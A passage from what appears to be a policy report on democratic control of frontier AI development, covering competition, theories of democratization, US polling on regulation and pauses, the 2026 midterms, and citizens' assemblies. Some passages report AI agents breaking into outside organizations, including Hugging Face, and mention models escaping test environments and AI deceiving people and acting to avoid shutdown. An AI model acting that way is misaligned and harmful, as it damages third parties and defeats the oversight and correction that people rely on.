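### Whether competition can reward safety

Competition can also favor careful companies. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files wants one that won't delete them, so developers compete partly on reliability. Even under competitive pressure, a company will sometimes hold back a model that does badly in alignment tests, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

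Customers mainly reward safety that they can see and that protects them. They have little reason to pay for the safety of others, such as the outside organizations that models broke into in 2026, which may not have been customers of the developer responsible.

Liability could fill part of this gap by making developers pay for harm to third parties. It works only if victims can find out who harmed them. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Liability also works badly for the largest disasters, because any company has a limit to what it can pay, and no one could sue after human extinction. If a hypothetical company worth $500 billion caused $2 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a quarter of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would reflect only part of the harm.

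Some people hope for a race to the top, in which one developer adopts a safer practice and its rivals follow to protect their reputations. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find some support for this in their model. If a firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large compared with what each lab would be worth without it, but speed up if the prize is small.

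Concern for its reputation gives a company less reason to prevent a catastrophe than to prevent a smaller accident. According to UChicago Harris's (2026) summary of the paper, causing a catastrophe is bad for business, but the damage falls on every firm, including those not to blame. A smaller accident does more harm to the reputation of the company that caused it. Harris is the policy school where two of the three economists work.

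A small race to the top occurred in September 2026, when Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators and OpenAI matched the promise within hours. But admitting evaluators is a small sacrifice for a developer compared with giving up part of its lead. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capability research is a better test, because it delays the company's research. If rivals adopted the same wait without a law requiring it, that would be much stronger evidence that competition can spread caution.

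## What democratic control means and the case for it

Even if competition rewarded caution, executives would still decide how much caution was enough. Supporters of democratic control think this shouldn't be up to them, even if they decide well. But "democratizing AI" has several meanings, most of which have little to do with control.

### Four meanings of democratization

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the term. Democratizing use means making AI available to more people, as a free chatbot does. Democratizing development means helping more people build it, as when more than 1,000 volunteers developed the language model BLOOM over about a year. Democratizing profits means sharing the money AI makes more widely. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, a company would commit to donating a meaningful part of its profits in any year when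 they exceeded, say, 1% of the world's economic output. Democratizing governance means giving the people affected by AI more influence over whether, how and by whom it is developed and used.

Arguments about the pace and safety of AI development are about governance. A person can use a chatbot every day, and even receive a share of the profits, without any say in whether the company trains a stronger model. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* argues that access achieves only part of the democratic ideal, because democracy depends on a fair and equal procedure for making collective decisions.

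Wider access can come at the expense of shared control. When Stability AI let anyone download its image generator, Stable Diffusion, more people could use and develop it. But as *4 ways to think about democratizing AI* points out, people could also easily modify the software to make damaging fake pictures of real people, and Stability AI had decided on its own that everyone should have it. Seger and colleagues put governance first, arguing that wider access is valuable only if it fits the interests and values of the people it affects, so a public that chose to restrict a dangerous model would be acting democratically.

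People can control technology they could not build themselves. Elected governments, for example, license nuclear reactors and shut them down, though very few people can run one. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) nevertheless calls the hope for democratic control of large language models illusory, because designing and producing them takes so much technical and organizational effort. It compares them to nuclear power, which only powerful central bodies can run. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) also think that community projects can't realistically overcome the cost and scale of training such models. These are good reasons to doubt that the public will ever build frontier models together, but they don't rule out democratic control.

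### Public, expert and democratic oversight

Public oversight means that bodies acting for the public supervise developers and can see, judge and correct what those developers do. It is democratic if the overseers answer to the people, through elections, representative assemblies or direct participation. Democratic control is democratic oversight with the power to settle a decision, for instance by forbidding a training run.

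Oversight is expert when the overseers know the subject, whether or not it is democratic. If a company hires a panel of scientists to check its work, their oversight is expert but not public. If an elected government appoints the same scientists to an agency and can dismiss them, their oversight is also public and, indirectly, democratic. A commission of specialists who chose their own successors would not be democratic, even if it sincerely served the public.

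In *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI*, Siddarth says that cautious technocrats tend to sacrifice participation for safety, while people who put participation first tend to sacrifice progress. Siddarth thinks society needs participation, safety and progress.

### Good results and fair procedure

Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine two arguments for using democratic methods to decide whose values should guide AI. The first is that these methods lead to better outcomes. The second is that they prevent illegitimate authority or coercion, whatever the outcomes. The paper also considers an alternative, epistocracy, in which the people who know most decide.

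The two defenses can favor different institutions. Suppose an expert commission would judge nine out of ten dangerous training runs correctly and an elected body eight out of ten. Someone who cares only about results should prefer the commission. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) object to resting the case on results because democracy would then lose its justification as soon as anyone found a more accurate method.

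One argument for democratic control relies on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea of domination. People are dominated if others can determine the conditions of their actions without being subject to the same power in return, so even a kind and competent ruler can dominate them. By this standard, a company's good decisions about safety don't fully justify leaving those decisions to the company.

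Some evidence suggests that people care about procedure for its own sake. Wielinga and Buijsman cite a 2019 experiment in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Participants thought the algorithm was fairer when they could try other divisions and discuss them, even though 80% of the groups kept the original one. Explaining how the algorithm worked had no such effect. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that the participants may simply have discovered that the algorithm had already found the best division. Dividing goods is also very different from risking a catastrophe, and many people would surely give up some of their say for a large gain in safety.

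But nobody knows which kind of body would make the best decisions about frontier AI. When results are this uncertain, fairness should count for more than it does in the commission example, where the success rates are known.

### The argument in five steps

The argument for democratic control runs roughly as follows:

1. Frontier developers' decisions put grave risks on everyone.
2. People who bear such risks should have a say in the decisions.
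3. The executives who make the decisions do not answer to those people.
4. Markets and share ownership do not make the executives answerable.
5. So control should pass to bodies that do answer to them.

A risk can be grave without being likely, so a skeptic can't reject the first step just by calling the grave risks speculative. A one-in-1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. The companies are also badly placed to make this objection because they themselves warn that AI could cause human extinction, as *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) points out. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at zero will have to be persuaded by smaller harms, such as the break-ins of 2026, which support more limited control.

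Developers' decisions also bring benefits. Austin quotes Sam Altman as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and for people having agency. Altman may be right, but running an AI company does not qualify him to decide for other people how much danger they should accept, and for what reward.

### How many people should have a say

The second step comes from political philosophy's all-affected principle, which holds that everyone should be able to influence the collective decisions that affect them (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to a basic intuition about what democracy is good for: people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives because without one they are likely to be subject to forces they can hardly control.

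But almost every decision affects somebody. When a baker retires, her regular customers can no longer buy her bread, but few people would let them vote on her retirement. It is also hard to know in advance whom a decision will affect, so a cautious version of the principle would include everyone the decision might affect, which could be nearly everyone in the world.

Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, accepts much of this. He thinks that in an ideal world, democracy could justifiably have no limits on who gets a vote but should still limit what people may vote on. The baker could then keep control of her retirement because it is her own business, even though it affects her customers.

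The argument for democratic control of frontier AI can also rest on a narrower principle that covers only grave risks people haven't chosen and can't avoid. This excludes the baker's customers. Someone would still have to decide which risks are grave enough, but legislatures routinely make such decisions. The principle would include everyone when the risk is extinction, because that risk threatens everyone.

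People can have a say without having an equal vote on every question. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss giving people more voting weight on decisions that affect them more. They also discuss giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. Under the first system, people living beside a planned data center would have extra weight in deciding whether to build it. On decisions about a catastrophe that could kill anyone, everyone would have roughly equal weight.

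People can be consulted about a decision without having power over it. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of participation to show the difference. On the lowest rungs, the authorities educate or manipulate citizens into supporting a decision. In the middle, they ask for opinions that carry little weight. On the highest, citizens share, receive or hold the power to decide. Maas and Moreno Inglés think real control would require, for instance, the option of refusing an AI system altogether, which organizers often leave out when they invite people to help design one. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) likewise makes whether to build the system at all the first collective decision. A company that asks a thousand people how its next model should behave, but not whether to train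 it, keeps the most important decision for itself.

### Whom executives answer to

An executive answers to people if he has to explain his decisions to them and they can act when the explanation is poor. Austin complains that "nobody elected" Altman to decide how much harm the world should accept. Karpf makes a similar complaint about Dario Amodei, though he thinks Amodei means what he writes. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals if they get in the company's way, and good intentions don't give outsiders a way to prevent that.

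Executives at frontier AI companies answer to boards, investors and courts, and their staff can resign. However, no US federal law requires them to get permission before a training run. Boards can dismiss executives, but the public chooses neither the boards nor the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors.

Kornbluh sees this as an old problem. Uber said it didn't employ drivers, Airbnb said it wasn't a hotel, and platforms said they weren't publishers, each claiming to be too new for the existing rules. She calls this "tech exceptionalism" and notes that older communications companies had specific duties to the public. Her comparison works well for ordinary duties such as protecting users' data. It helps less with deciding how fast to develop a technology, because older industries offer few examples of a regulator setting the overall pace of research.

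Customers give companies some reason to be careful, but people who never bought the product can't boycott it. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy into Anthropic, but shareholders' influence depends on how much they own. Google's $10 billion purchase at the November sale was roughly ten million times the size of a $1,000 stake, and most of the people who bear the risk own no shares at all. Even a company run by its small shareholders would answer to people who profit from its growth, which is a poor substitute for answering to the people it might harm.

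### What voters know

Most voters can't judge whether an interpretability result is sound or a test environment is secure. This problem extends beyond AI. *Democracy and representation*, a chapter from Sydney University Press, says that people lack the information, analytical skill and imagination to form stable preferences about everything that affects them. If frontier AI is unusually dangerous and hard to understand, that might seem a strong reason to leave it to specialists.

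Part of the answer is to separate technical questions from questions about values. Estimating how likely a model is to escape its test environment takes technical expertise, but engineers have no special authority on whether a faster search for new drugs is worth that risk. An essay from Publix says that technical expertise "is not the only expertise needed" for good collective decisions about AI. Voters or their representatives could set the acceptable level of risk, and specialists could judge whether a model meets it.

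The division is imperfect, because specialists who dislike the public's choice can present it as technically impossible. Bachmann and colleagues want a democratic body with expert advisers to decide how much weight each group's preferences get at each stage of development, so that experts can't simply override the public with technical arguments. They also suggest that organizations with enough expertise could represent people who lack it. Many of the best-informed specialists work for the developers, so leaving the whole decision to experts could return much of it to the industry.

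Donahue argues in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy* that rule by the knowledgeable would be wrong even if the common objections to it failed, because it denies a people the chance to achieve something morally together. This may be true, but it is a weak argument when survival is at stake, because most people would accept a smaller part in a collective achievement if it made a catastrophe much less likely.

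Another common defense of democracy is that voters don't need expertise if they can remove a government that performs badly. This defense works for a recession or a failed policy, but voters could not remove a government after human extinction. Democratic control of frontier AI therefore needs bodies that can judge risks beforehand. Citizens' assemblies, whose members study a question before deciding, are one attempt to give ordinary people enough knowledge to judge it.

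A majority can also be intolerant. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, warns against a kind of democracy that assumes the majority has discovered the true values and pushes ideological minorities to go along. This is a good reason to keep a public body's powers narrow. It could have the power to decide whether developers may train a dangerous model, but not which opinions chatbots express.

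### Himmelreich's case against democratizing AI

The best-known critique comes from Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*. Its target is the demand that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Himmelreich makes five objections to this:

1. The demand has weak grounds. Democratic participation takes money and time and can lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. One arises when a system coerces people, has a pervasive impact on their lives or organizes their cooperation. States do all three. AI by itself does none of them, because any coercion or pervasive impact comes from the institutions that use it.
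2. It is redundant. Developed countries already have democratic laws and institutions that can set standards for AI, and experts, developers and entrepreneurs can make the detailed decisions, such as what data to train a model on.
3. Participation takes resources that the most marginalized people lack, including time, money and social connections. More participation can therefore give even more influence to people who already have it.
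4. It is morally short-sighted. The public can overlook moral problems, and broad participation can create new ones.
5. It is the wrong kind of response to injustice. If a hiring algorithm discriminates, a vote may not fix it, and the majority may not even mind.

Himmelreich wants to improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that carry out collective decisions, rather than add more direct participation. He doesn't conclude that elected governments should leave AI alone.

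Maas and Moreno Inglés dispute the first objection. They argue that AI coerces people in a broad sense, because medicine, finance and the courts now depend on it so heavily that nobody can opt out. They also think a system's effects can't be separated from those of the institutions around it. This definition of coercion is too broad, since it would also apply to electricity. Wielinga and Buijsman give a better example in social media, where the algorithms make the pervasive impact possible.

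Wielinga and Buijsman respond to the charge of redundancy by pointing out that laws leave many important choices open. A law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text, for example, does not settle whether companies may replace translators with AI that produces watermarked output. They accept that unequal resources are a problem and suggest paying participants. They would also focus on governance rather than design, because design demands more work from participants. On the fifth objection, they think a process that effectively represented oppressed groups would probably help with injustice, though other remedies might work better.

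*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* takes a position closer to Himmelreich's. It shares the goal of making AI democratically legitimate but favors indirect oversight, because direct participation could be expensive and burden citizens. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue that eight common skeptical arguments about democratizing AI are misconceptions, though they grant that democratization may have real drawbacks.

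Himmelreich's objections are much weaker against democratic control of frontier development than against public participation in designing every algorithm. A model that breaks out of a test can harm people even if no court, employer or other institution has chosen to use it. Deciding whether to allow training above a certain level of danger is also much closer to setting a standard than to choosing training data, so by Himmelreich's own distinction it is a matter for democratic institutions. Someone could agree with nearly all of his paper and still want a regulator that answers to an elected legislature.

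### Whether elected government is enough

A more practical version of the redundancy objection is that the public already has a say through elections. American voters elect Congress, and if Congress hasn't required permission for training runs, that may be a democratic decision too. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who says the agency could already enforce rules on the industry much more aggressively. The country may therefore lack the political will to oversee AI rather than the institutions to do it.

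Kornbluh replies that Washington is "captured by the interests of a few tech titans". If so, elections alone won't make the government accountable. Capture is a real danger, but the charge needs more evidence than Congress's failure to pass a law the critic wants. If that were enough, "democratic" would just mean "cautious". Elections can also bring change, and Kornbluh reports that Adam Hamilton, the senator-elect for Kansas, wants an AI regulator modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For now, the US seems to need laws that give its existing government the power to see and stop dangerous work more than it needs a new form of democracy.

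Even a perfectly responsive American government would answer only to Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. Fung and Gray note that democracy within national borders gives outsiders no way to influence decisions that profoundly affect them. Seger and colleagues list this among the limits of existing democratic institutions. Kornbluh thinks no democracy can hold AI companies accountable on its own, because they operate everywhere. She adds that international efforts make no progress without US backing.

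National control is still worth having, even if the whole world can't vote. An American regulator would give hundreds of millions of people some control over decisions that a few executives now make. Americans would die in a global catastrophe too, so they have a strong reason to prevent one. Their interests could diverge more from everyone else's over smaller harms, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure abroad.

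### Three test cases

OpenAI shelved a risky model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision was probably good, but it wasn't democratic, because OpenAI wrote the alignment standards, ran the tests and chose to act on the results, and it could have done otherwise. Still, a company hardly needs the public's permission to refrain from imposing a risk. Democratic oversight would have mattered if OpenAI had decided to release the model, because a body answerable to the public could then have overruled it, though such a body might never need to use that power.

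In the fall of 2026, the elected US government came close to ordering frontier AI developers to accelerate. According to Austin, President Trump threatened them with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. In late September, the companies' leaders signed a voluntary agreement at the White House that allowed them to meet regularly about safety standards. The next morning, the chairman of the FTC revealed that his agency had been investigating several of the signatories for weeks. An FTC official said the country had to win the race "absolutely".

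Austin calls this undemocratic, partly because polls show that most Americans want safety standards even if they slow development. Polls alone don't establish that, since elected governments often go against them and voters can punish those governments later. Austin's complaint about the process is stronger, because the administration decided alone what to permit and what to threaten, without a law, a transparent procedure or a public vote. The president answers to voters, so his orders have some democratic authority, but a private meeting and a threat of prosecution give the public little chance to examine the reasons. If Congress debated the risks openly and then passed a law to speed up development, that decision would be democratic even if it turned out to be disastrous.

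*One country's majority accepts a risk that others bear.* Suppose a country of 100 million people held a fair referendum on training a very dangerous model, and 60 million voted in favor. If a disaster could kill anyone on Earth, 0.75% of the world's eight billion people would have accepted the risk for everyone. The decision would be democratic within the country, but people elsewhere would bear the danger with no way to hold the voters to account, much as they have no way to hold the executives to account today. A treaty that let other countries object would partly correct this, although many of the governments that signed it would not answer to their own people.

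## What the public wants

Nobody has held a referendum on training frontier models, so the evidence of what people want comes from opinion polls, most of them American, and from the US elections of November 2026. Anyone who appeals to the public's wishes needs to know how firm they are. Section 6 covers the separate question of whether majority opinion should decide.

### More rules and a slower pace

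Sixty-six percent of Americans want more regulation of AI and 12% want less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share wanting more has risen six points since December 2025, and now includes 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of adults support requiring developers to "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", while 9% oppose it. The poll interviewed 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, 2026, about two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. Gallup had a similar result in 2025, when 80% wanted to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred speed.

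Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so for them slower development isn't a drawback of standards, although these questions seem to present it as one. In an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, conducted the same week as Quinnipiac's, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share who say too fast varies between polls. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported earlier in September that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast.

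A Wall Street Journal poll found less support for regulation than Quinnipiac did. Austin reports that 57% favored immediate federal regulation, but doesn't give the poll's date, sample or exact wording. The words "immediate" and "federal" may explain some of the gap, because many people who want rules don't trust Washington to write them. In a Fox News poll from early 2026, 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

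### Support for a pause

Most Americans also back a pause when a pollster asks about it on its own. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* covers a 2025 survey that told people some experts had proposed a pause and asked whether they agreed. Two months later, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, commissioned its own poll, reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Quinnipiac instead offered four options for the pace of development and asked which came closest to people's views.

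| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | July 30 to August 4, 2025; 1,509 US adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% for, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute | September 29 to October 5, 2025; 2,000 US adults | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% for |
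| Future of Life Institute | Same poll | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 24 to 27, 2026; 1,202 US adults | What US AI companies should do about the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Support for stopping was less than half as high in the Quinnipiac poll, where people could choose to slow down instead. The polls are a year apart and differ in other ways, but the break-ins of 2026 should have raised support for stopping. Many people who say yes to a pause probably just want developers to be more careful.

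The Wall Street Journal poll found 63% support for a pause, but according to Austin, the pause covered both AI development and data-center construction. Respondents could have supported it because they worried about either electricity bills or superintelligence.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm's full report on the Future of Life Institute survey, gives another reason for caution. Respondents rated several approaches to AI separately, so they could agree with almost any that sounded sensible without having to choose between them. Since 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, at least 37% must have supported both. Among respondents who worked in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 52% also supported unrestricted development.

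Respondents had also just read a description of superhuman AI, including the view of many researchers that it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description wasn't one-sided, since it mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", but most Americans have not read anything like it. The institute notes that people who knew more about AI wanted tighter safeguards. This is partly a result of how knowledge was measured, because the test gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down.

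### When slowing down has a price

President Trump and others who oppose strict AI rules argue that such rules would give China the lead in AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. But the question included a reason for each side without mentioning that the country might lose its lead by developing AI carefully.

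In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if that potentially meant ceding the lead to China. A majority did, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less supportive, but more of them favored regulation than opposed it.

Voters care about keeping the lead, but they seem to care more about safety. An earlier Change Research survey found majority support for keeping the lead, and 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought staying ahead of China was important. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half felt that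 way about competing with China. Still, "potentially ceding the lead" is an abstract loss, and a question about Chinese cyberattacks that American defenses could not stop might get a different answer.

Americans are also divided about the international cooperation that a pause would probably need. In a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters, Fox News found a 51–49 split on coordinating with other countries.

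The public may be less willing to give up medical progress than a lead over China. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, more than for any other benefit listed. At least 47% must therefore have both given that answer and supported an immediate pause. The pollster did not ask whether they would still support a pause that delayed cures by, say, five years, so nobody can yet claim that the public would accept such a delay.

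### How much people care

Most people say AI regulation is urgent when pollsters ask about it on its own. In the May Fox News poll, 40% called it extremely urgent and 37% very urgent. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to prioritize AI, but still rank it behind inflation and the economy.

People who want regulation may not have frontier safety research in mind. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 73% see a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. A third see a high risk of human extinction, which is a large share for such a severe outcome but half as many as worry about jobs. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. A law against misuse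 might satisfy the larger group without slowing the training of AI models.

British polling shows a similar demand for rules, with 89% wanting an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. But a British trial published in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, suggests that the risk of extinction does little to make people act. In the trial, 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. Environmental harm motivated them most, scoring 100 on the group's index of willingness to act, while job losses scored 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter signed a real petition for AI regulation, though they had just read about the harms.

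Activism fits this pattern, as data centers have clearly moved more people to act than the prospect of superintelligence has. PauseAI's biggest protest up to February 2026, held in London that month, drew about 300 people. Around the same time, a petition against one proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures. The numbers aren't directly comparable, since signing takes less effort than marching.

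### Votes against data centers

On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict construction. According to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026), the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

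The results fit most of the polling. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed a local AI data center, with 48% of all respondents strongly opposed, as reported in May (Jones, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 2026). In Quinnipiac's polls, opposition to a data center in people's own community rose from 65% in March to 72% in September (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026).

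One poll got very different results. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that in a survey by the consultancy Milltown Partners, only 34% would oppose a data center near their home and 38% would support one. The other 28% took neither side, which may explain some of the gap with Gallup. In the same survey, 49% supported a moratorium on new data centers and 16% opposed it. These attitudes are evidently less settled than the election results suggest.

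A pause in training could appeal to many of the voters who oppose data centers, since frontier developers can't train larger models without more computing capacity. But a vote against a data center is weak evidence of support for a pause. Campaigners against the projects mostly talk about electricity bills, water and air pollution, so a warehouse that used as much water and power might have met the same resistance. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* found that 14% named a negative view of AI itself as their top concern.

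Opposition to data centers can grow even when people's views of AI don't change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of adults opposed new data centers in their area, up 12 points from February and March, while their broader views of AI stayed stable.

Some of this opposition is also conditional. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that support for statewide moratoriums softens if companies promise to pay the related electricity costs and limit local environmental damage. Navigator Research tested two replies to an argument for data centers based on jobs and competition with China. A call to build while protecting consumers beat that argument by 44 points, but a call to slow or stop construction beat it by only 4. Paying electricity costs doesn't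 make frontier models safer, so people who drop their opposition in return were probably not objecting to frontier models.

Some evidence points the other way. Only 8% of the opponents in Milltown's survey knew of a data center near their home, which means many of them must object to something other than a building they can see. That could be AI, but it could also be the prospect of higher bills. Whatever voters intended, a town that rejects a data center doesn't stop a developer from building it somewhere else.

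### The midterms and the money behind them

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November, but their victory doesn't give them a clear mandate on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party. Although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, voters had many other reasons to oppose his party.

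Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the AI publication Transformer, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well.

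The best-known industry group, Leading the Future, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By mid-October 2026, it and its affiliates had spent only $28.4 million (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). They spent $8.2 million of this opposing Alex Bores in a New York congressional race. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff objected.

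*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates of both parties by then. That total covers many donors, so it isn't directly comparable to one group's spending, but the industry's opponents evidently had enough money to be heard. The election is a slightly poorer guide to public opinion because money helped pro-safety candidates too. Some of that money came from AI researchers and from Public First, a group backed by Anthropic. A few hundred well-paid people who think AI might kill everyone can have a large effect on a campaign without being typical of voters.

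### Which rules the polls support

Particular rules get very high support in polls. In June 2026, 89% of the 1,690 adults in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* wanted developers to publish safety-test results, 89% wanted independent reviews before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. The last question is easy to agree with because it describes a system already found to pose a risk. In practice, people argue about how much evidence the government should need and who should judge it.

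The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) used a tougher test, pairing policies with the strongest objections to them. The 1,007 likely voters it surveyed in June preferred mandatory safeguards to both no regulation and a ban. Majorities in both parties favored mandatory standards over deregulation.

People agree less about who should enforce the rules. Navigator Research found that people most trust independent experts from outside government and the industry. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports another poll, in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. An agency that relied on outside experts might satisfy both preferences, but the polls don't show which of the bills before Congress (see section 9) voters would choose.

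The polls are strong evidence that the public wants rules for AI, and fairly good evidence that it wants independent testing of powerful models before release. Gallup found 72% in favor of independent testing in 2025, before the break-ins, and later polls by other firms found even more support for similar rules. A legislator who voted to require such tests could reasonably say that most Americans want them. A vote to halt training would be harder to defend this way, because although several polls found majorities for a pause, only 30% chose to stop when slowing down was also an option.

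## Citizens' assemblies and other direct public input

Opinion polls capture what people think before they have studied a question, and answers about pausing AI development change with the wording of the question. A citizens' assembly gives a small group time to study the issue. Organizers choose members by lot to represent a population, and the members hear evidence, deliberate, and make recommendations or decisions. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* reports that the OECD had counted almost 600 such bodies by November 2021.

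### How an assembly works

Taiwan used an assembly in 2024 to deal with fraudulent online ads that contained deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. The digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what people should do about the ads. Tang recalls that thousands volunteered to take part.

Volunteers are not typical of the people contacted. Even if 10,000 had come forward, they would have been 5% of those who got the message, and they probably had more free time or stronger feelings about scams than the rest. Organizers therefore make a second selection from the volunteers so that the members match the population on traits such as age, sex and region. Taiwan's ministry picked 447 people this way. Matching does not correct for unmeasured differences, such as existing distrust of technology companies.

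The size of the assembly matters too. If a population is evenly split on a question, 95% of random samples of 447 people will have about 45% to 55% on a given side. With 40 people, the range is about 35% to 65%. A narrow vote in a small assembly is therefore weak evidence of what a second assembly would decide. This is a good reason to require more than a bare majority.

Members next hear from experts and people with opposing interests, then deliberate in small groups. In Taiwan they met online in rooms of ten. AI only facilitated, and a member had to convince the other nine before an idea went further, as Tang explains. A language model then combined the proposals from all the rooms into one package. According to Tang, 85% of members agreed to it and the rest said they could live with it.

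Other assemblies vote on proposals one at a time. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 residents spent three weekends considering how the county government should use AI. They worked more than 1,000 hours in total and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

Most assemblies can only advise, so what happens to their proposals depends on what the authorities have promised. Ireland's assemblies broke decades of political deadlock on same-sex marriage and abortion, as One Project's *How to Make AI* notes, but voters changed the constitution in referendums. In France, 150 citizens spent seven weekends drawing up 149 proposals on climate policy. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", then rejected some, and parliament weakened others. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay by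 an advocate of assemblies, says 60% were implemented. Any such figure depends on how one counts partly implemented proposals.

In Taiwan, parties across the legislature backed the assembly's package, and Tang says impersonation ads fell by 94% within a year. However, that figure comes from the former minister who convened the assembly, and some scammers may have moved to other methods. Agreement was also fairly easy because almost nobody defends scam ads, whereas slowing frontier AI would have powerful opponents.

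### Landemore and Tang's global assembly

Landemore and Tang proposed a far more ambitious assembly in September 2026. It would represent the diversity of humanity, help the public set the pace of frontier AI, and be independent of developers and national governments. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), Landemore, Sorota and Tang had already called for a global assembly alongside local ones. They cited as a precedent the Conference on the Future of Europe, in which randomly chosen citizens from across the European Union deliberated together.

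Independence matters because the assembly is meant to reassure the United States that China is slowing down too, and vice versa (see section 5). The assembly would rely on both governments' trust rather than coercion, and neither is likely to trust it if it works for the other. If the assembly succeeded, American labs and officials would also lose their main argument against binding rules, which is that China would win.

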